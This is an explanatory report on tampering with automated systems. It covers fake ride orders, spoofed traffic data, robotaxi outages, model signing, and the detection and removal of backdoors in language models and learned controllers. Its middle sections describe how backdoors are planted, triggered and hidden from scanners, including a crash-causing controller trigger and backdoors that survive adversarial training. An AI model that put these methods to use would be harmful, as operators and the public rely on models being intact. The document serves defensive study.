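### What would stop false orders?

*Zubers Against Zlyfts Apocalypse* (2016) studied an attacker who uses fake reservations to control part of a taxi fleet. The researchers modelled the city as a network of queues, in which the operator keeps sending cars back to areas that run short. They used an optimisation program to choose the most damaging fake reservations. The program repeatedly improved some of its choices while holding the rest fixed. One defence is to make such attacks expensive.

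The attack is meant mainly to leave passengers without taxis, rather than to block roads. In the model, an attacker could use fake reservations to drain any number of taxis from chosen areas, which the researchers demonstrated by drawing a "Cal" logo in Manhattan. Each additional fake reservation did less damage than the last. Using data from 75 million taxi trips, the researchers estimated that countermeasures could protect services in New York if they raised the cost of an attack above $15.

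Such an estimate applies best to an attacker who compares costs with benefits, such as a rival company. At $15 a person, the San Francisco prank would have cost $750 instead of $250. The higher cost might put off some pranksters, but it would do little to deter an organised group with a political cause. An attacker who uses other people's accounts pays nothing.

Lei and Ukkusuri simulated an attacker who uses stolen accounts to order rides at chosen points, then cancels each order after three minutes, just before the service would charge a fee. They modeled the attack as two nested problems. The attacker picks the locations of the false orders, and the service then matches all the orders to cars as well as it can. The attacker therefore has to predict how the service would match the orders for each possible choice of locations.

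The simulation covered three working days in New York in April 2023, with a 30-minute attack in the middle of each 90-minute run. The researchers compared random false orders with two planned attacks. The first was designed only to reduce the number of real passengers who got a car, and the second was also designed to draw traffic through a congested area. A limited number of stolen accounts significantly reduced the service's performance. The first planned attack usually did more harm, but the second could be worse in the evening rush.

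The simulated service had two defences. An account could place only one order at a time, and after cancelling it had to wait five minutes before ordering again. Each account could therefore hold a car for three minutes out of every eight. To keep 60 cars busy all the time, the attacker would need:

60 × 8 / 3 = 160 accounts

Without the five-minute wait, an attacker would need only 60 accounts. The wait nearly triples that number, which helps if accounts are hard to get but helps much less if an attacker can buy them in bulk. It would have made no difference in San Francisco, where each person needed to place only one order.

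The attacker in this simulation also knows where the free cars are. Lei and Ukkusuri conclude that sharing those locations in real time creates a significant risk. Passenger apps often show nearby cars on a map, and limiting how often an app can request the map doesn't reliably stop someone from collecting the positions. A service could blur the positions or show fewer cars, but this would make it somewhat harder for honest customers to tell whether a ride is close.

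False orders are hard to distinguish from real demand. Sixty orders to one street within five minutes look suspicious, but the end of a concert produces the same pattern, as Walz pointed out. A service that blocked every such burst would strand real concertgoers. Banks have the same problem with false positives. *A Survey of AI-Related Cyber Security Risks and Countermeasures in Mobility-as-a-Service* (2024) describes proposals to use machine learning to spot fake users and manipulated data. The service could, for example, look for accounts that were created on the same day or share a device. That would help against one person with many accounts but not against 50 people with their own phones.

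The service could instead limit how many cars it sends to any one street, no matter who orders them. The toy street has room for 10 extra cars every five minutes, so a cap at that rate would prevent the queue. Sixty real concertgoers would then wait up to half an hour for a ride, though they might have waited that long anyway if the cars had jammed the street. An attacker could get around the cap by spreading orders over neighbouring streets, but would then need many more orders.

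### Traffic systems that learn

Drivers and dispatch systems also rely on estimates of traffic speed, which navigation apps make partly from the speeds of people's phones. In 2020 the German artist Simon Weckert put 99 phones in a small cart and pulled it through Berlin. His video shows Google Maps marking traffic jams on the streets where he walked.

Google's method is more complicated than a simple average, but an average shows why this could work. Suppose ten real cars are driving at 40 km/h while the 99 phones move at 4 km/h:

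(10 × 40 + 99 × 4) / 109 = 7.3 km/h

An app that uses this figure will steer drivers away from an empty street. If 20 of the 40 cars that normally use that street every five minutes move to a parallel street that already carries 40, the second street gets 60. It can handle only 50, so after half an hour 60 cars are waiting there in a real jam. This attack, too, works through the inputs, and it would affect a model's parameters only if the company later trained a traffic forecast on the false speeds.

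Other research does alter a model. In *Stop-and-Go*, Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020) planted backdoors in a controller that had learned to prevent traffic jams. The work builds on an earlier experiment in which drivers tried to go round a circular track at the same steady speed. Nothing was blocking the track, but small differences between the drivers soon grew into waves of braking and accelerating. Other researchers later showed that one well-controlled car could smooth the waves out.

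Wang and colleagues simulated a 230-metre ring with 21 vehicles, one of them self-driving. The car's controller learned by trial and reward, and its reward at each step was, in simplified form:

reward = (1 − average speed error / desired speed) + (1 − average change in speed / largest possible change)

Neither part can fall below zero, and both cover all the vehicles, so the car scores well only when every vehicle moves steadily at about the right speed. The trained controller removed the waves in about 50 seconds.

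The researchers then retrained it on a mixture of ordinary and malicious examples. The trigger was a particular combination of the self-driving car's speed, the speed of the car in front and the distance between them, which an attacker could create by driving in front. In one version of the attack, the trigger made the self-driving car brake hard and then accelerate, and the waves returned within about half a minute. In the other, the self-driving car sped up when it should have braked and hit the attacker's car from behind, so that the attacker could claim on the insurance. The crash attack worked in all 20 simulations with different starting conditions.

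Without the trigger, the backdoored controller performed almost as well as the original, with an average total reward of 468.2 against 469.2. The trigger was also hard to detect. Wang and colleagues measured how far it lay from ordinary traffic data, allowing for the way speeds and distances normally vary together. The congestion trigger scored 15.5, and 99% of genuine examples fell within 27.0, so a filter that discarded only unusual records would have kept it.

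This is the clearest demonstration that someone could cause congestion by altering a model, but it falls well short of showing that an attacker could jam a city. The attacker has to supply the altered controller and also drive the car in front. The results for the single-lane ring come from a closed loop with no junctions, where a traffic wave can only travel back round to the car that started it. One self-driving car in 21 is also a far larger share of traffic than most cities have. However, if one company's controller ran in thousands of cars, a single corrupted update could reach all of them.

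### When nobody is driving

Human drivers limit the damage in ways that a dispatch system doesn't have to plan for. A taxi driver who reaches a street full of empty taxis can guess that something is wrong, call the passenger, cancel and drive away. The drivers in Moscow still got stuck, probably because each received one ordinary-looking order and found out about the others too late. But every car had a driver who could move it once the road cleared.

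An operator of driverless cars has more central control. Waymo could stop sending cars to two blocks of San Francisco without persuading any drivers. In November 2026 it paused service in the city after several of its cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). The same week, it restricted its cars' use of freeways across the US (Digital Journal, *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban*, 2026). An intruder who gained the same controls could presumably stop the cars just as widely.

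The worst recent stoppages had no known attacker. On the evening of March 31, 2026, robotaxis run by Apollo Go, owned by the Chinese company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. A traffic police officer said at least 100 had stopped (The Express Tribune, 2026), out of a city fleet of over 1,000 (Caixin Global, 2026). Some cars stalled on elevated roads and trapped passengers for up to two hours, and other vehicles ran into a few of them, but police reported no injuries.

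Police blamed a suspected system failure. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought the cars had probably lost contact with the company's central system and that their driving software had not failed (Wang, 2026, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*). One passenger heard an automated message about a "network issue" after half an hour, which fits that explanation but doesn't confirm it. A few weeks later, China suspended new permits for driverless cars (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*).

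A car that stops in a live lane does more harm than one that only adds to the traffic. Suppose the toy street has two lanes and a stalled car blocks one of them for half an hour, halving the flow from 50 cars to 25 every five minutes. Normal traffic brings 40 cars every five minutes, so 90 are waiting by the time somebody moves the stalled car, and the queue takes another 45 minutes to clear. Sixty extra taxis that kept moving left 50 cars waiting.

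Removing the cars can also be slow. If 10 crews each need 15 minutes per car, including travel, they need two and a half hours to move 100 cars. In 2022, several driverless cars from Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, got stuck at one San Francisco junction. Holderith reports that employees took hours to arrive and drive them away, and attributes the failure to faulty software. When a power cut knocked out traffic signals in the same city in December 2025, Waymo's cars blocked roads and impeded emergency vehicles. The head of the city's emergency department later complained that police and other responders were having to move robotaxis themselves. Gioino reports that Waymo has since updated its software.

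| | Taxis with drivers | Driverless cars |
|---|---|---|
| Who can recognise a false order | The service and each driver | The operator |
| How the operator stops the flow of cars | Cancels orders and relies on drivers to leave | Cancels orders and redirects the cars |
| What happens if the central system fails | Drivers lose their orders but can still drive | Cars may stop where they are |
| Who moves a stuck car | Its driver | Remote staff, a crew or the emergency services |

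Driverless fleets therefore seem better protected against a burst of false orders, as long as the operator notices, but more exposed to a failure of their central systems or an attack on them. In *A San Francisco ‘tech prankster’ got 50 Waymos ordered onto the same*, Hong (2026) writes that each connected component of a robotaxi gives hackers another possible way in, and that attackers are more likely to target the systems around the cars than to take over the steering. Louay Abdelkader of QNX, which sells software to carmakers, told Hong that every connected vehicle carries some cyber risk. QNX benefits from such warnings, but his seems reasonable, because a lost connection may have been enough to stop 100 cars in Wuhan.

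Cities are becoming more exposed as robotaxi fleets grow. By August 2026 Waymo was expanding across 15 US cities, and its cars kept meeting situations they weren't prepared for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). Zhu argues that a robotaxi in trouble should pull over instead of stopping in traffic. A car that could do this without contacting the central system would leave the lane open whether the connection had failed by accident or an attacker had cut it.

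## Can tampering with a model be detected and undone?

A company can easily check whether the model it runs is the one it approved, as long as it kept a trustworthy record of the original. Telling whether the approved model already had a backdoor is much harder. Detectors have done well in blind tests, mostly on small models, but no scanner can rule out a backdoor in a large language model. Removing a backdoor from a large language model without damaging the model is also still unsolved.

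### Is it the approved model?

The simplest check is to compare the model file's hash with the one recorded earlier. With SHA-256, a common hash function that produces 256 bits, the chance that an altered file matches by accident is about 1 in 2^256. But an intruder who can overwrite the model file may also be able to overwrite the recorded hash.

A digital signature lets a bank detect that its fraud-detection model has been altered. Whoever approves the model uses a private key to compute a signature from the model file's hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. An intruder without the private key can't produce a valid signature for an altered file. The bank's software can check the signature each time it loads the model and refuse to start if the check fails.

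*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard for signing the several files that usually make up a model. The standard comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. The signing program hashes each file, including the weights and configuration, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. A model altered by an attack like DeepPayload, which adds operations around the original weights, would therefore fail the signature check if the altered file is listed in the manifest.

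The project released version 1.0 of its signing software in April 2025, according to *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025). By July, the model-sharing sites NGC (owned by NVIDIA) and Kaggle (owned by Google) had integrated the standard, according to OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025).

Users also have to know whose signature to expect, because anyone can sign an altered model under their own name and the signature will be valid. Google (2023) argued that signing would expose attacks like Mithril Security's edited GPT-J, because the altered copy would either fail the signature check or be traceable to its maker. In the second case, users would detect the attack only if they noticed that the signer wasn't the original developer.

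### What a signature can't show

If an attacker poisons the training data, the developer may sign the resulting model without knowing about the poisoning. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, develops a partial remedy in which the developer signs a record of how it made the model. The record would help a company find every model trained on a dataset that turns out to be poisoned, but it wouldn't show that the dataset was poisoned.

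A signature check cannot catch a malicious change that somebody approved. If Two Sigma had signed its approved parameters and checked them every morning, the next check would have caught the zeroed decorrelation values, unless the employee who changed them could also sign them.

Access logs can help catch insiders who tamper with a model, because they record which account changed what and when. Comparing the log with the list of approved changes exposes any unexplained change to a parameter database. The log should be on a separate system, so that an administrator who alters the model can't also erase the entry. The log identifies only the account, so an intruder with a stolen password will appear under someone else's name.

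Companies can also invalidate a developer's signature themselves. Smith and Ingram explain in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) that companies often convert a model to less precise numbers so that it runs on cheaper hardware. The converted file no longer matches the developer's signature, so the company has to sign its own version.

Researchers have built models that misbehave only after this conversion, which rounds their weights. Rounding to whole numbers, for example, would turn 2.49 into 2 and 2.51 into 3, making a small difference much larger. An attacker can choose weights that work well until they are rounded. The company therefore needs to test the converted model as well as the original.

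### Checking the copy in memory

A signature check at loading also misses changes made later. In *Hands Off*, Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026) demonstrate this with a malicious software library that edits a small language model's weights in GPU memory. The edit changed the model's answer without changing the file on disk. Most security software watches for opened files, new programs and network traffic, and the edit involved none of these.

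Stealthium sells a sensor that links each GPU operation to the code that requested it, so an edit by an unexpected library should stand out. The company's employees tested the sensor in their own laboratory. They describe the part that detects changes to the weights themselves as ongoing research.

Such a sensor would probably struggle to catch a Rowhammer flip, because no program instructs the GPU to write to the weights. A more direct check hashes the weights in memory at intervals and compares the result with the approved hash. An 8-billion-parameter model with 16-bit weights takes up 16 gigabytes, which an A6000 GPU can read in about 0.02 seconds. Hashing takes longer than reading, but a check every few minutes might still be practical.

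Error-correcting memory can repair altered bits without waiting for a check. GPUHammer reports that turning it on slows machine-learning work on an A6000 by up to 10% and takes up 6.25% of the memory. That seems a reasonable tradeoff for a model on a shared cloud machine, but less so for one on a bank's own server.

| What happened | Signature check at loading | Access log | Repeated memory check |
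|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder replaced the stored file | Detects it | Shows the account used | Detects it after the next reload |
| An insider changed the model and signed it | Misses it | Shows the account used | Misses it |
| A program edited the loaded weights | Misses it | Usually misses it | Detects it |
| Rowhammer flipped a bit | Misses it | Misses it | Detects it |
| The supplier delivered a backdoored model | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

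### Looking for a backdoor in the weights

Somebody has to examine the model itself to catch the case in the last row. The largest public test of methods for this is TrojAI, IARPA's programme on backdoors. Reese and colleagues describe two main approaches.

The first method, weight analysis, can be done without running the model. Researchers collect clean and backdoored models of the same kind and summarise each layer's weights with numbers such as the mean, the spread and the largest value. They then train a classifier to tell the two groups apart and apply it to the suspect model.

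A team from the University of California San Diego used a simpler version that looks only at the last layer, where each possible answer has its own row of weights. If a trigger has to turn any image into "speed limit", that row tends to accumulate unusually large positive weights. Suppose the rows for five road signs add up to 4.1, 4.3, 4.4, 4.6 and 7.9. Dixon's Q-test, a standard test for a single outlier, divides the gap beside the suspicious number by the full range:

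Q = (7.9 − 4.6) / (7.9 − 4.1) = 0.87

For five numbers, anything above about 0.71 is unusual at the 95% level, so the last sign deserves a closer look. This method works best on a trigger that affects every class. A backdoor that only makes the model misread stop signs as speed limit signs needs a smaller change.

Weight analysis is fast. In six of the seven rounds for which Reese and colleagues report times, one team's program took between 9 and 50 minutes to examine all the models. But the method needs examples to learn from, and it gets less accurate as models grow, because a backdoor in a large network can consist of many tiny changes.

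### Working backwards to the trigger

The second approach, trigger inversion, tries to reconstruct the trigger. For an image classifier, the program picks a target answer, starts with an arbitrary patch and repeatedly adjusts it to minimise:

error(model's answer to image with patch, target answer) + λ × size of patch

The number λ sets how strongly the program penalises large patches. The program repeats the search for each possible target. Suppose the model recognises five types of sign. If making it misread other signs as the target takes a patch of about 300 pixels for four of the types, but only 20 for the fifth, the small patch may be a planted trigger. The program then pastes that patch onto new images and measures how often the model misreads them as the fifth type.

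Text is harder because a program can't change a word slightly. One solution is to let each position hold a weighted mixture of words, such as 70% "red" and 30% "blue", and gradually force the mixture towards a single word.

The search can be slow. For one set of models that locate objects in images, the organisers allowed 10 minutes per model, but several existing scanners would have needed 50 hours on average. A team led from Purdue University cut this to a few hundred seconds by focusing on the most suspicious objects and answers.

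### Blind tests on 19,264 models

The TrojAI organisers built 19,264 models for the tests, about half of them backdoored. Teams could practise on some of the models, but NIST ran their detectors on hidden ones, using machines cut off from the internet. The teams therefore could not inspect the test models by hand.

The main score, AUC, is the chance that a detector rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The table gives one team's results for weight analysis and the best listed result in each round for trigger inversion and related methods.

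| Type of model | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion and related methods |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | – | 0.86–0.93 |
| Object detection | 0.75 | 0.93–0.96 |
| Language tasks (smaller models) | 0.95 | 0.92–0.95 |
| Learned controllers | 0.95–0.99 | 1.00 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.72–0.99 | 0.71–0.99 |
| Large language models | – | 1.00 |

Other teams scored as low as 0.61 with trigger inversion. Most image detectors from one round also did much worse when the organisers ran them on models from two other rounds, although one team's later programs improved.

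In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues found that the success of existing detectors depended on how intensively the attacker had trained the model on poisoned data. Backdoors were harder to detect when this training was unusually light or heavy, and an attacker can choose either.

A detector that scores well in testing can still raise mostly false alarms in practice, because half the test models were backdoored and probably very few real ones are. Suppose a detector catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. In a test with 500 of each, 450 of its 500 alarms are correct. Among 10,000 downloaded models, of which 10 are backdoored, it raises 9 correct alarms and 999 false ones.

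### Triggers that nobody planted

Some alarms are hard to classify as true or false. If most of the cows in a model's training images stand on grass, the model may learn to treat grass as evidence of a cow, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut much like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call these weaknesses natural trojans. They are worth fixing, but they don't show that anyone tampered with the model.

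The Purdue team's Ex-Ray program tries to distinguish planted triggers from natural ones. It compares the features that a suspected trigger changes with the features that normally distinguish the two classes. For example, if a patch makes Alex look like Brian by giving him Brian's nose, the trigger is probably natural. Ex-Ray raised one scanner's accuracy by 17–41%.

Language models have even more harmless triggers. The forum post *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* gives the example of starting a prompt with "Respond Spanish:", which reliably changes the language of the answer. The post argues that nobody can defend against a good backdoor without knowing what the attacker wants. That seems too strong, since some scanners find backdoors without that information, but a defender who has it needs to search far fewer behaviours.

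### Why the perfect language-model scores mislead

The perfect scores for large language models in the table come from a round with only 12 hidden models. The triggers in that round were also unusually easy to find. A model trained on a fixed phrase such as "mercury laboratory thermometer" would complete it when given only the first word. In the whole programme, 194 of the 19,264 models were large language models.

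BAIT, the Purdue team's detector for language models, looks for the attacker's chosen output instead of the trigger. It tries each token in the vocabulary as a first word and checks whether the model continues with the same text after many unrelated prompts. The team reports an average AUC of 0.98 in its wider tests. But when Microsoft researchers tried BAIT on their own backdoored models, it detected 43% of those in one model family, 77% in another and 92% in a third.

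Trying every possible trigger is hopeless. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the number of five-token triggers is:

32,000^5 = 3.4 × 10^22

Testing every candidate trigger phrase would take about a billion years at a million phrases a second. A trigger can also be a topic or the way a conversation develops, in which case there are no fixed words to find. Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models make traditional detection methods obsolete.

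### Scanners from 2026

The Microsoft researchers avoid this search by getting the model to reveal the trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples they trained on. Their scanner works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and collect 510 outputs under different settings.
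2. Look for pieces of text that recur in the outputs.
3. Put each piece in front of ordinary questions and measure its effect. A likely trigger makes the output more predictable and very different from usual, while the model pays little attention to it when processing the rest of the prompt.
4. Test the ten best candidates, and flag the model if one of them changes its behaviour enough.

Part of the trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't need the exact trigger. It detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoor produced a fixed sentence, and 5 of 6 whose backdoor produced insecure code. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters.

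The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13 (0.8^13). Step 4 also requires a way to measure the harmful behaviour. The researchers used one test for repeated sentences and another for insecure code, and checking for a model that approves fraud would require another.

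The scanner may miss backdoors like Lazarus, because an attacker who edits neurons directly doesn't have to train the model on poisoned examples that it could memorise. Topic-based triggers are another problem. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports an experiment with a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about a fictional franchise. Only 1 of 512 random outputs was related to the franchise. The experiment tested the idea of leakage, not Microsoft's full scanner, which uses many more settings.

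Another scanner, described in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), analyses how further training has changed a model's weights. At first, it wrongly flagged 2 of 6 clean models because their developers had trained them at a slower rate than the models used to set the threshold. After the researchers adjusted for the size of the changes, it flagged none of the 6 and still caught all 50 backdoored models in that test.

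Both scanners need the model's files, which customers who use a model over the internet don't have. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tests a method that needs only the model's answers, by repeatedly feeding them back in as prompts. Across six backdoored models, the method found triggers in 23 of 1,067 attempts, with 2 false alarms in 1,185 attempts on clean models (0.17%). At that rate, if attempts were independent, 200 attempts on a clean model would have a 29% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The method found nothing in 200 attempts on one backdoored model.

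### Backdoors that no scanner can find

In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that no scanner with a realistic amount of computing time can find every backdoor. The proof covers attackers who train the model themselves and then hand it over.

Their first result applies to any classifier, if the defender can only submit inputs and see the outputs. The attacker adds a rule:

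output = the attacker's choice, if the input contains the attacker's valid digital signature

output = the usual answer, otherwise

The attacker hides a cryptographic signature in small details of the input. The defender would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. The proof assumes that secure signatures exist, which cryptographers widely believe but nobody has proved. A defender who can read the model's code might notice the rule that checks for the signature.

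The second result holds even if the defender sees all the weights and the training data, but it covers only certain simple models. One type computes many features of the form cos(2π(g·x + b)), where x is the input and g and b are random, and then learns how much weight to give each feature. An honest developer draws each g from an ordinary random distribution. The attacker picks a secret change s to the input and draws each g so that g·s is close to a whole number plus a half. In simplified form:

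cos(2π(g·(x + s) + b)) ≈ −cos(2π(g·x + b))

Adding s therefore reverses the sign of every feature, which reverses the model's decision. To anyone who doesn't know s, the values of g look like ordinary random numbers. Telling them apart would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible.

These results rule out a scanner guaranteed to catch every backdoor, but a scanner could still catch most of the backdoors attackers actually plant. The second proof doesn't cover large language models or ordinary deep networks. The first does, but the attacker has to fit a signature into the input, typically about 500 bits. That is easy to hide in an image but hard to fit into the few payment details a thief controls.

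The theorem also doesn't affect hash checks, because a company with a trusted copy only has to see whether two files match. It doesn't rule out disabling a backdoor without finding it, either. For example, adding random noise to an image could destroy a hidden signature.

### Why removal is unreliable

Removing a backdoor is easy if the model doesn't have to work afterwards. TrojAI's "fidelity" score therefore multiplies the reduction in the attack's success rate by the share of normal performance that remains. If a repair cuts attack success from 90% to 9% and accuracy from 95% to 90%:

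fidelity = ((0.90 − 0.09) / 0.90) × (0.90 / 0.95) = 0.85

For image classifiers, the best reported method corrects the model's internal signals by comparing them with those from 300 reference images. Its score is 0.94 in one part of the programme's report and 0.97 in another.

The results for large language models were much worse. On a leaderboard from late 2024, the top entry scored 0.52 and the organisers' sample program scored 0.45. The improvement is very small, because a program that changes nothing gets full marks on every clean model. After the top entry's repairs, the attacks still worked 66% of the time. Another entry cut this to 41%, but its repaired models scored 25% on a four-choice knowledge test, no better than guessing.

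Recognising a trigger and acting on it can involve different parts of a model. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch from English to French or German when they see a trigger. Some internal features identified the trigger almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch, while suppressing other features stopped it. An engineer who removes the most obvious sign of a backdoor may therefore leave the behaviour in place.

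Training can also hide a backdoor. In earlier experiments by Anthropic, adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so the models stopped misbehaving on similar prompts but still responded to the real trigger.

Newer methods have better reported results. *BackFlush* (2026) cut attack success from 95–99% to below 1% for several kinds of trigger, including typos and repeated phrases. But the researchers knew which triggers to test afterwards. A company that has found one backdoor can't test this way for others it doesn't know about, so it can't be sure the model is clean.

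### Restoring a clean model

Replacing a tampered model is usually safer than repairing it. The company first has to close the route the attacker used, or the attacker can make the change again. It should also keep the altered model as evidence. It can then restore a signed copy from storage the attacker couldn't write to.

Reloading a model frequently limits how long a change made only in memory can last, even if nobody notices the change. Reese and colleagues describe how Apple's Private Cloud Compute, a system for running AI models on remote servers, continually replaces its computing environments, which has the same effect.

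Choosing the right copy to restore can be harder when the backdoor came from poisoned data. If the company knows the trigger and has 64 successive versions, it can test the middle one, discard the half that can't contain the first bad version, and repeat. Six or seven tests are enough, as long as the backdoor stayed in the model once it appeared.

Restoring the model doesn't undo its past decisions. The bank can run the payments from the affected period through the clean copy and look for different results. The €900 payment in the first toy example scored 0.25 after the attacker cut the new-device weight, and it would score 0.71 again on the clean copy. The bank could then contact the customer and try to recover the money.

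If no clean copy of the model exists, the company has to retrain it on data it has checked, although the filters described earlier can miss carefully crafted poisoned data. A bank can retrain a small fraud model from scratch. Most users of a large language model can't afford to do that, and would do better to return to the developer's original release or switch to another model.

Selective amnesia, which one of the TrojAI teams developed, is a less resource-intensive option for some models. The engineer first trains the model on randomly labelled data until it forgets both its normal task and the backdoor, then retrains it on the normal task with a small set of correct examples. The method worked well in the team's tests on image and language tasks, but it doesn't guarantee that the backdoor is gone.

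### Limiting what the output can do

Detection and repair can both fail, so a company should also limit the damage a bad output can cause. Smith and Ingram recommend testing models in isolation before use and limiting automation in agentic systems. In the web-server demonstration described earlier, the agent's malicious command would have failed if the server had blocked downloads from unknown addresses, even with the backdoor still in place.

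Dose caps apply the same principle to insulin, and a bank can apply it to payments. Suppose the bank lets its model approve no more than €1,000 per customer per day and sends anything above that to a separate check. A thief with access to 30 accounts could then steal at most €30,000 a day through the model's approvals, no matter how someone had altered the model. The limit has to be in software that the model can't change. The bank also still has to discover the theft, because the possible loss reaches €900,000 after 30 days.

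## Who is legally responsible for keeping a model intact?

Someone who tampers with a working model for money usually commits a crime, whether they broke in or already had a password. The law is much less consistent about whether the model's owner must prevent the tampering. A company that wants to sell a new connected insulin pump in the US must show regulators how it will keep the pump secure. US banks have mostly non-binding guidance on their fraud models, and EU lawmakers explicitly left fraud detectors off their list of high-risk AI systems.

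### Outsiders

The main US law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). It doesn't mention AI models, but its terms are broad. The text on GovInfo, the US government's document site, defines "damage" as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. An intruder who sets a fraud model's new-device weight to zero has probably done damage in this sense, even though the model still runs.

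The offence that best fits tampering is knowingly transmitting a program, information, code or command and thereby intentionally causing damage without authorisation. The word "command" matters for medical pumps because an attacker can send a pump a false order without changing its software. The maximum sentence depends mainly on the harm.

| Result of the intentional damage | Maximum prison term, first offence |
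|---|---|
| None of the harms below | 1 year |
| Losses of $5,000 in a year, a change to a patient's treatment, an injury or a threat to public safety | 10 years |
| Serious injury that the attacker attempted or recklessly caused | 20 years |
| Death that the attacker attempted or recklessly caused | Life |

The second row covers even a potential change to someone's treatment, so an attacker could face ten years in prison for an overdose that the patient noticed and stopped.

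A thief who uses a stolen login to release a held payment commits a different CFAA offence, access with intent to defraud, which carries up to five years. Wire fraud carries up to 20 years and covers schemes to get money by deception that use electronic communications. Because it doesn't require hacking, it also covers thieves who evade a fraud model or poison it with carefully chosen payments. It's less clear whether poisoning counts as damage under the CFAA, since the bank itself trains the model on the payments, and no court seems to have decided this.

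The San Francisco robotaxi prank is harder to fit into either law. A prosecutor could argue that the participants impaired the availability of the service, but each of them placed one ordinary order.

### Insiders with valid access

Some parts of the CFAA apply to people who "exceed authorised access", which the statute defines as using valid access to obtain or alter information they aren't entitled to obtain or alter. Prosecutors once used this against employees who broke workplace rules. The Supreme Court narrowed its meaning in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), in which a police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use. The Court held that he had not exceeded his access, because the test is whether a person is allowed into that part of the computer, whatever their motive.

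Sidley's *Van Buren in Action* (2025) describes how the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied this in August 2025. The court held that employees with legitimate access don't violate the CFAA by breaking their employer's computer-use policies if there is no evidence of "code-based hacking". At Two Sigma, many employees had access to the parameter database. An employee who skipped the firm's ticket procedure broke a policy, which is probably not enough to violate the CFAA under this test.

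But an employee with a valid password can still be guilty of the intentional-damage offence, because it requires a lack of authorisation to cause the damage, not to access the system. The Justice Department's *Chinese National Who Deployed Kill Switch Code on Employer's Network Sentenced* reports that Davis Lu, a software developer in Texas, put "kill switch" code on his employer's network and received a four-year sentence in 2025. The department's *Texas Man Convicted of Sabotaging His Employer's Computer Systems and Deleting Data* reports that his employer lost hundreds of thousands of dollars and that he had searched online for ways to hide processes and delete files quickly.

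A case about altered parameters would be harder to prove than Lu's, because Lu visibly disrupted his employer's systems, while Two Sigma's models kept producing plausible forecasts. A court would have to accept that changing a parameter without approval impairs a model's integrity. Jian Wu could also answer the charge that he had no authorisation with his claim that researchers commonly changed their own models.

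Prosecutors have not addressed that argument. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York listed no computer-misuse count among the charges against Wu, each of which carries up to 20 years in prison. It has not explained why, but the fraud charges depend on whether he deceived the firm to get paid, which may be easier to prove. In a separate civil case, the SEC is asking the court to make him give up his gains and pay a penalty, and to bar him from the investment-advice business.

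Fraud charges apply only when someone sought money or property. The employee whom xAI blamed for changing Grok's prompt had no known financial motive. If that person was allowed to edit the prompt and only bypassed the review, the damage offence may be the only part of federal law that applies. A court might not count adding a sentence to a prompt as damage.

Victims can also sue the attacker under the CFAA within two years of the act or of discovering the damage, generally if they lost at least $5,000. That loss includes the cost of assessing the damage and restoring the system. In January 2026 another appeals court, the Tenth Circuit, went further and held that the cost of an investigation counts even if it finds no corrupted data or damaged systems, according to *Tenth Circuit Broadens CFAA ‘Loss’ Beyond Technological Harm* on Eric Goldman's blog. The ruling could help a company that pays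 experts to check its model for a backdoor after a break-in and learns that the model is clean.

The CFAA doesn't let anyone sue over negligently designed hardware, software or firmware. A patient hurt because a pump was insecure would have to sue its maker under product-liability law. In the EU, a revised Product Liability Directive counts software as a product and makes cybersecurity a factor in whether a product is defective, but it covers only products that reach the market after December 9, 2026.

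### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The main security duties in the EU's AI Act apply to high-risk systems. Article 15 requires these systems to be accurate, robust and secure throughout their lifecycle, and to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, their developers must guard against data poisoning, model poisoning (which the Act describes as the manipulation of pre-trained components) and inputs designed to make a model produce errors. The Act also addresses feedback loops in systems that keep learning while in use, in which biased outputs become inputs for later operation.

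The phrase "third parties" might not cover insiders, such as a researcher who changes his own firm's model. The Act's requirements on risk management and record-keeping would still apply.

These duties are not yet in force. They were due to apply on August 2, 2026, but in July the EU published the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that delays them for many high-risk systems (Orrick's *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The new dates are December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems, in fields such as employment and access to essential services, and August 2, 2028 for systems built into regulated products (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly.

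Few of the systems in the three popular cases would be covered:

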